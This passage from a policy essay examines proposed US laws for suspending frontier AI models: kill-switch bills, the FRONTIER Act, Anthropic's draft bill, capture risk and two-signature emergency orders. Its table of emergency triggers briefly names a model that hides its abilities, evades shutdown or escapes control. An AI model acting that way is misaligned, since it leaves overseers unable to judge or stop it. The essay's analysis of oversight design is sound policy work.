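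OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that no state can fully match the federal government's expertise, resources and access for testing frontier models. That is probably true of classified weapons knowledge. But state officials could still read an outside evaluator's report and ask why the federal government had ignored it, which takes far fewer specialists than running the tests.

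American bills may remove this check while creating a federal power to block models. Stan (2026) reported in September that the Senate negotiators' draft would also override state AI laws (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A foreign regulator would remain, but it could do little for the critic's safe model if a federal order covered supply worldwide, as the June order against Fable 5 did.

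The court design protects that model best, provided that the president can't use another law instead. Anthropic has tried to close this gap in a draft bill shown to members of Congress. Under the bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt a model, and no other federal agency or official could suspend one. An order like the one against Fable 5 would then need a judge's agreement.

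The same clause makes the first case worse, because if a captured Commerce Department declined to go to court, no other federal agency could order a halt. The draft would also override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft, so the wording may change.

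Two agencies under one president do badly in the table because the first two cases are political. If a laboratory had quietly won over one agency without the president's help, the second might well have stopped the unsafe model.

### Suspending first and deciding later

A single director's only advantage in the table is speed, and a law can keep much of that speed by setting different rules for release and for emergencies. Before release, nobody depends on the model, so there is usually time to get a second signature. Once a model is in use and helping attackers, each day spent seeking a second signature may do more damage than taking the model offline for a few days.

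Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies support in both parties for mandatory "kill switches". In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make large developers build the technical means to shut down, slow or suspend their models. The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide when to use them, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that violations could cost up to $20 million a day.

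Even after consulting both colleagues, the Secretary could act against their advice, and the president can fire all three. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, a company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the Secretary would decide that request too, within five days. The company could also go to court.

The bills also define an emergency differently:

| Bill | What would justify an emergency order |
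|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A model that hides its abilities or evades shutdown, loss of control, or conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
| FRONTIER Act | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk, involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on about that scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |

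The wording of an emergency trigger affects the risk of capture. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material, which it can be long before any attack is near. A determined Secretary could therefore call many models an emergency. The death and damage thresholds in the Kill Switch Act are easier to check, but a suspension comes late if a model has to meet them first. Mehta suggests another trigger, a dangerous-capability test with a threshold known beforehand. Crossing the threshold would tighten the controls at once, and an official would have less room to invent a danger.

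A short suspension that lapses without a second signature would limit the damage from a bad order. Suppose that either of two officials can stop a model for three days, but it takes both to extend the order to 100 days. In the earlier example, each day off the market cost a company $5 million. If a faction has an independent 20 percent chance of controlling each official, it controls exactly one of them 32 percent of the time and both 4 percent of the time. The company's expected loss is

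0.32 × $15 million + 0.04 × $500 million ≈ $25 million,

compared with $100 million if one official could order the full 100 days alone. If half of each official's risk comes from a president who controls both, the loss rises to about $58 million. The second signature is therefore worth much more if it comes from someone the president can't fire, such as a judge.

A developer that has captured either official can also exploit this rule, because a justified suspension ends after three days if that official refuses to sign. The law could require an official who won't sign to publish a reason, let a judge sign instead, and bar repeat orders on the same evidence.

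The first order should be as narrow as the danger allows. Officials could slow a model, switch off one ability or limit it to verified users, while hospitals and security teams keep their access. A narrow order would do less harm than a full shutdown if the warning turned out to be wrong, and officials who know that may be more willing to act when the warning is right.

### Safeguards that get in each other's way

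Rotation weakens an agency's expertise, and a short deadline worsens the loss. A reviewer who needs ten days to learn an unfamiliar laboratory's systems has used a third of a 30-day review before testing anything. Khan thinks CAISI will have to hire from the laboratories, which makes conflict-of-interest rules necessary. These rules further reduce the number of available reviewers. If five of the twelve reviewers in the earlier example can't work on a given laboratory's models because they used to work there or reviewed its last release, the other seven can form only two teams of three. The agency could let the excluded reviewers brief the new team in a recorded meeting but give them no part in the decision.

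Every outside check also lets more people read a file that the agency wants to keep secret. A second approver, a judge, an advisory board and a foreign regulator can't do much with a redacted summary. Officials can reduce the risk of leaks by having these reviewers read the file in one secure place instead of sending them copies. Clearances take time to arrange, so an agency that requests them only when the first disputed model arrives will probably miss its deadline.

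The last conflict is that requiring many signatures can make it less clear who is responsible. A law can reduce this problem by giving each signer a separate question to answer. One signer might certify that the cyber tests were adequate and another that the safeguards worked, while a single named official would be responsible for the decision as a whole.

If the default rule counts a signer who misses the deadline as having agreed, the public record should show this next to the signer's name. An official who stayed silent to avoid a hard decision would still be responsible for it.
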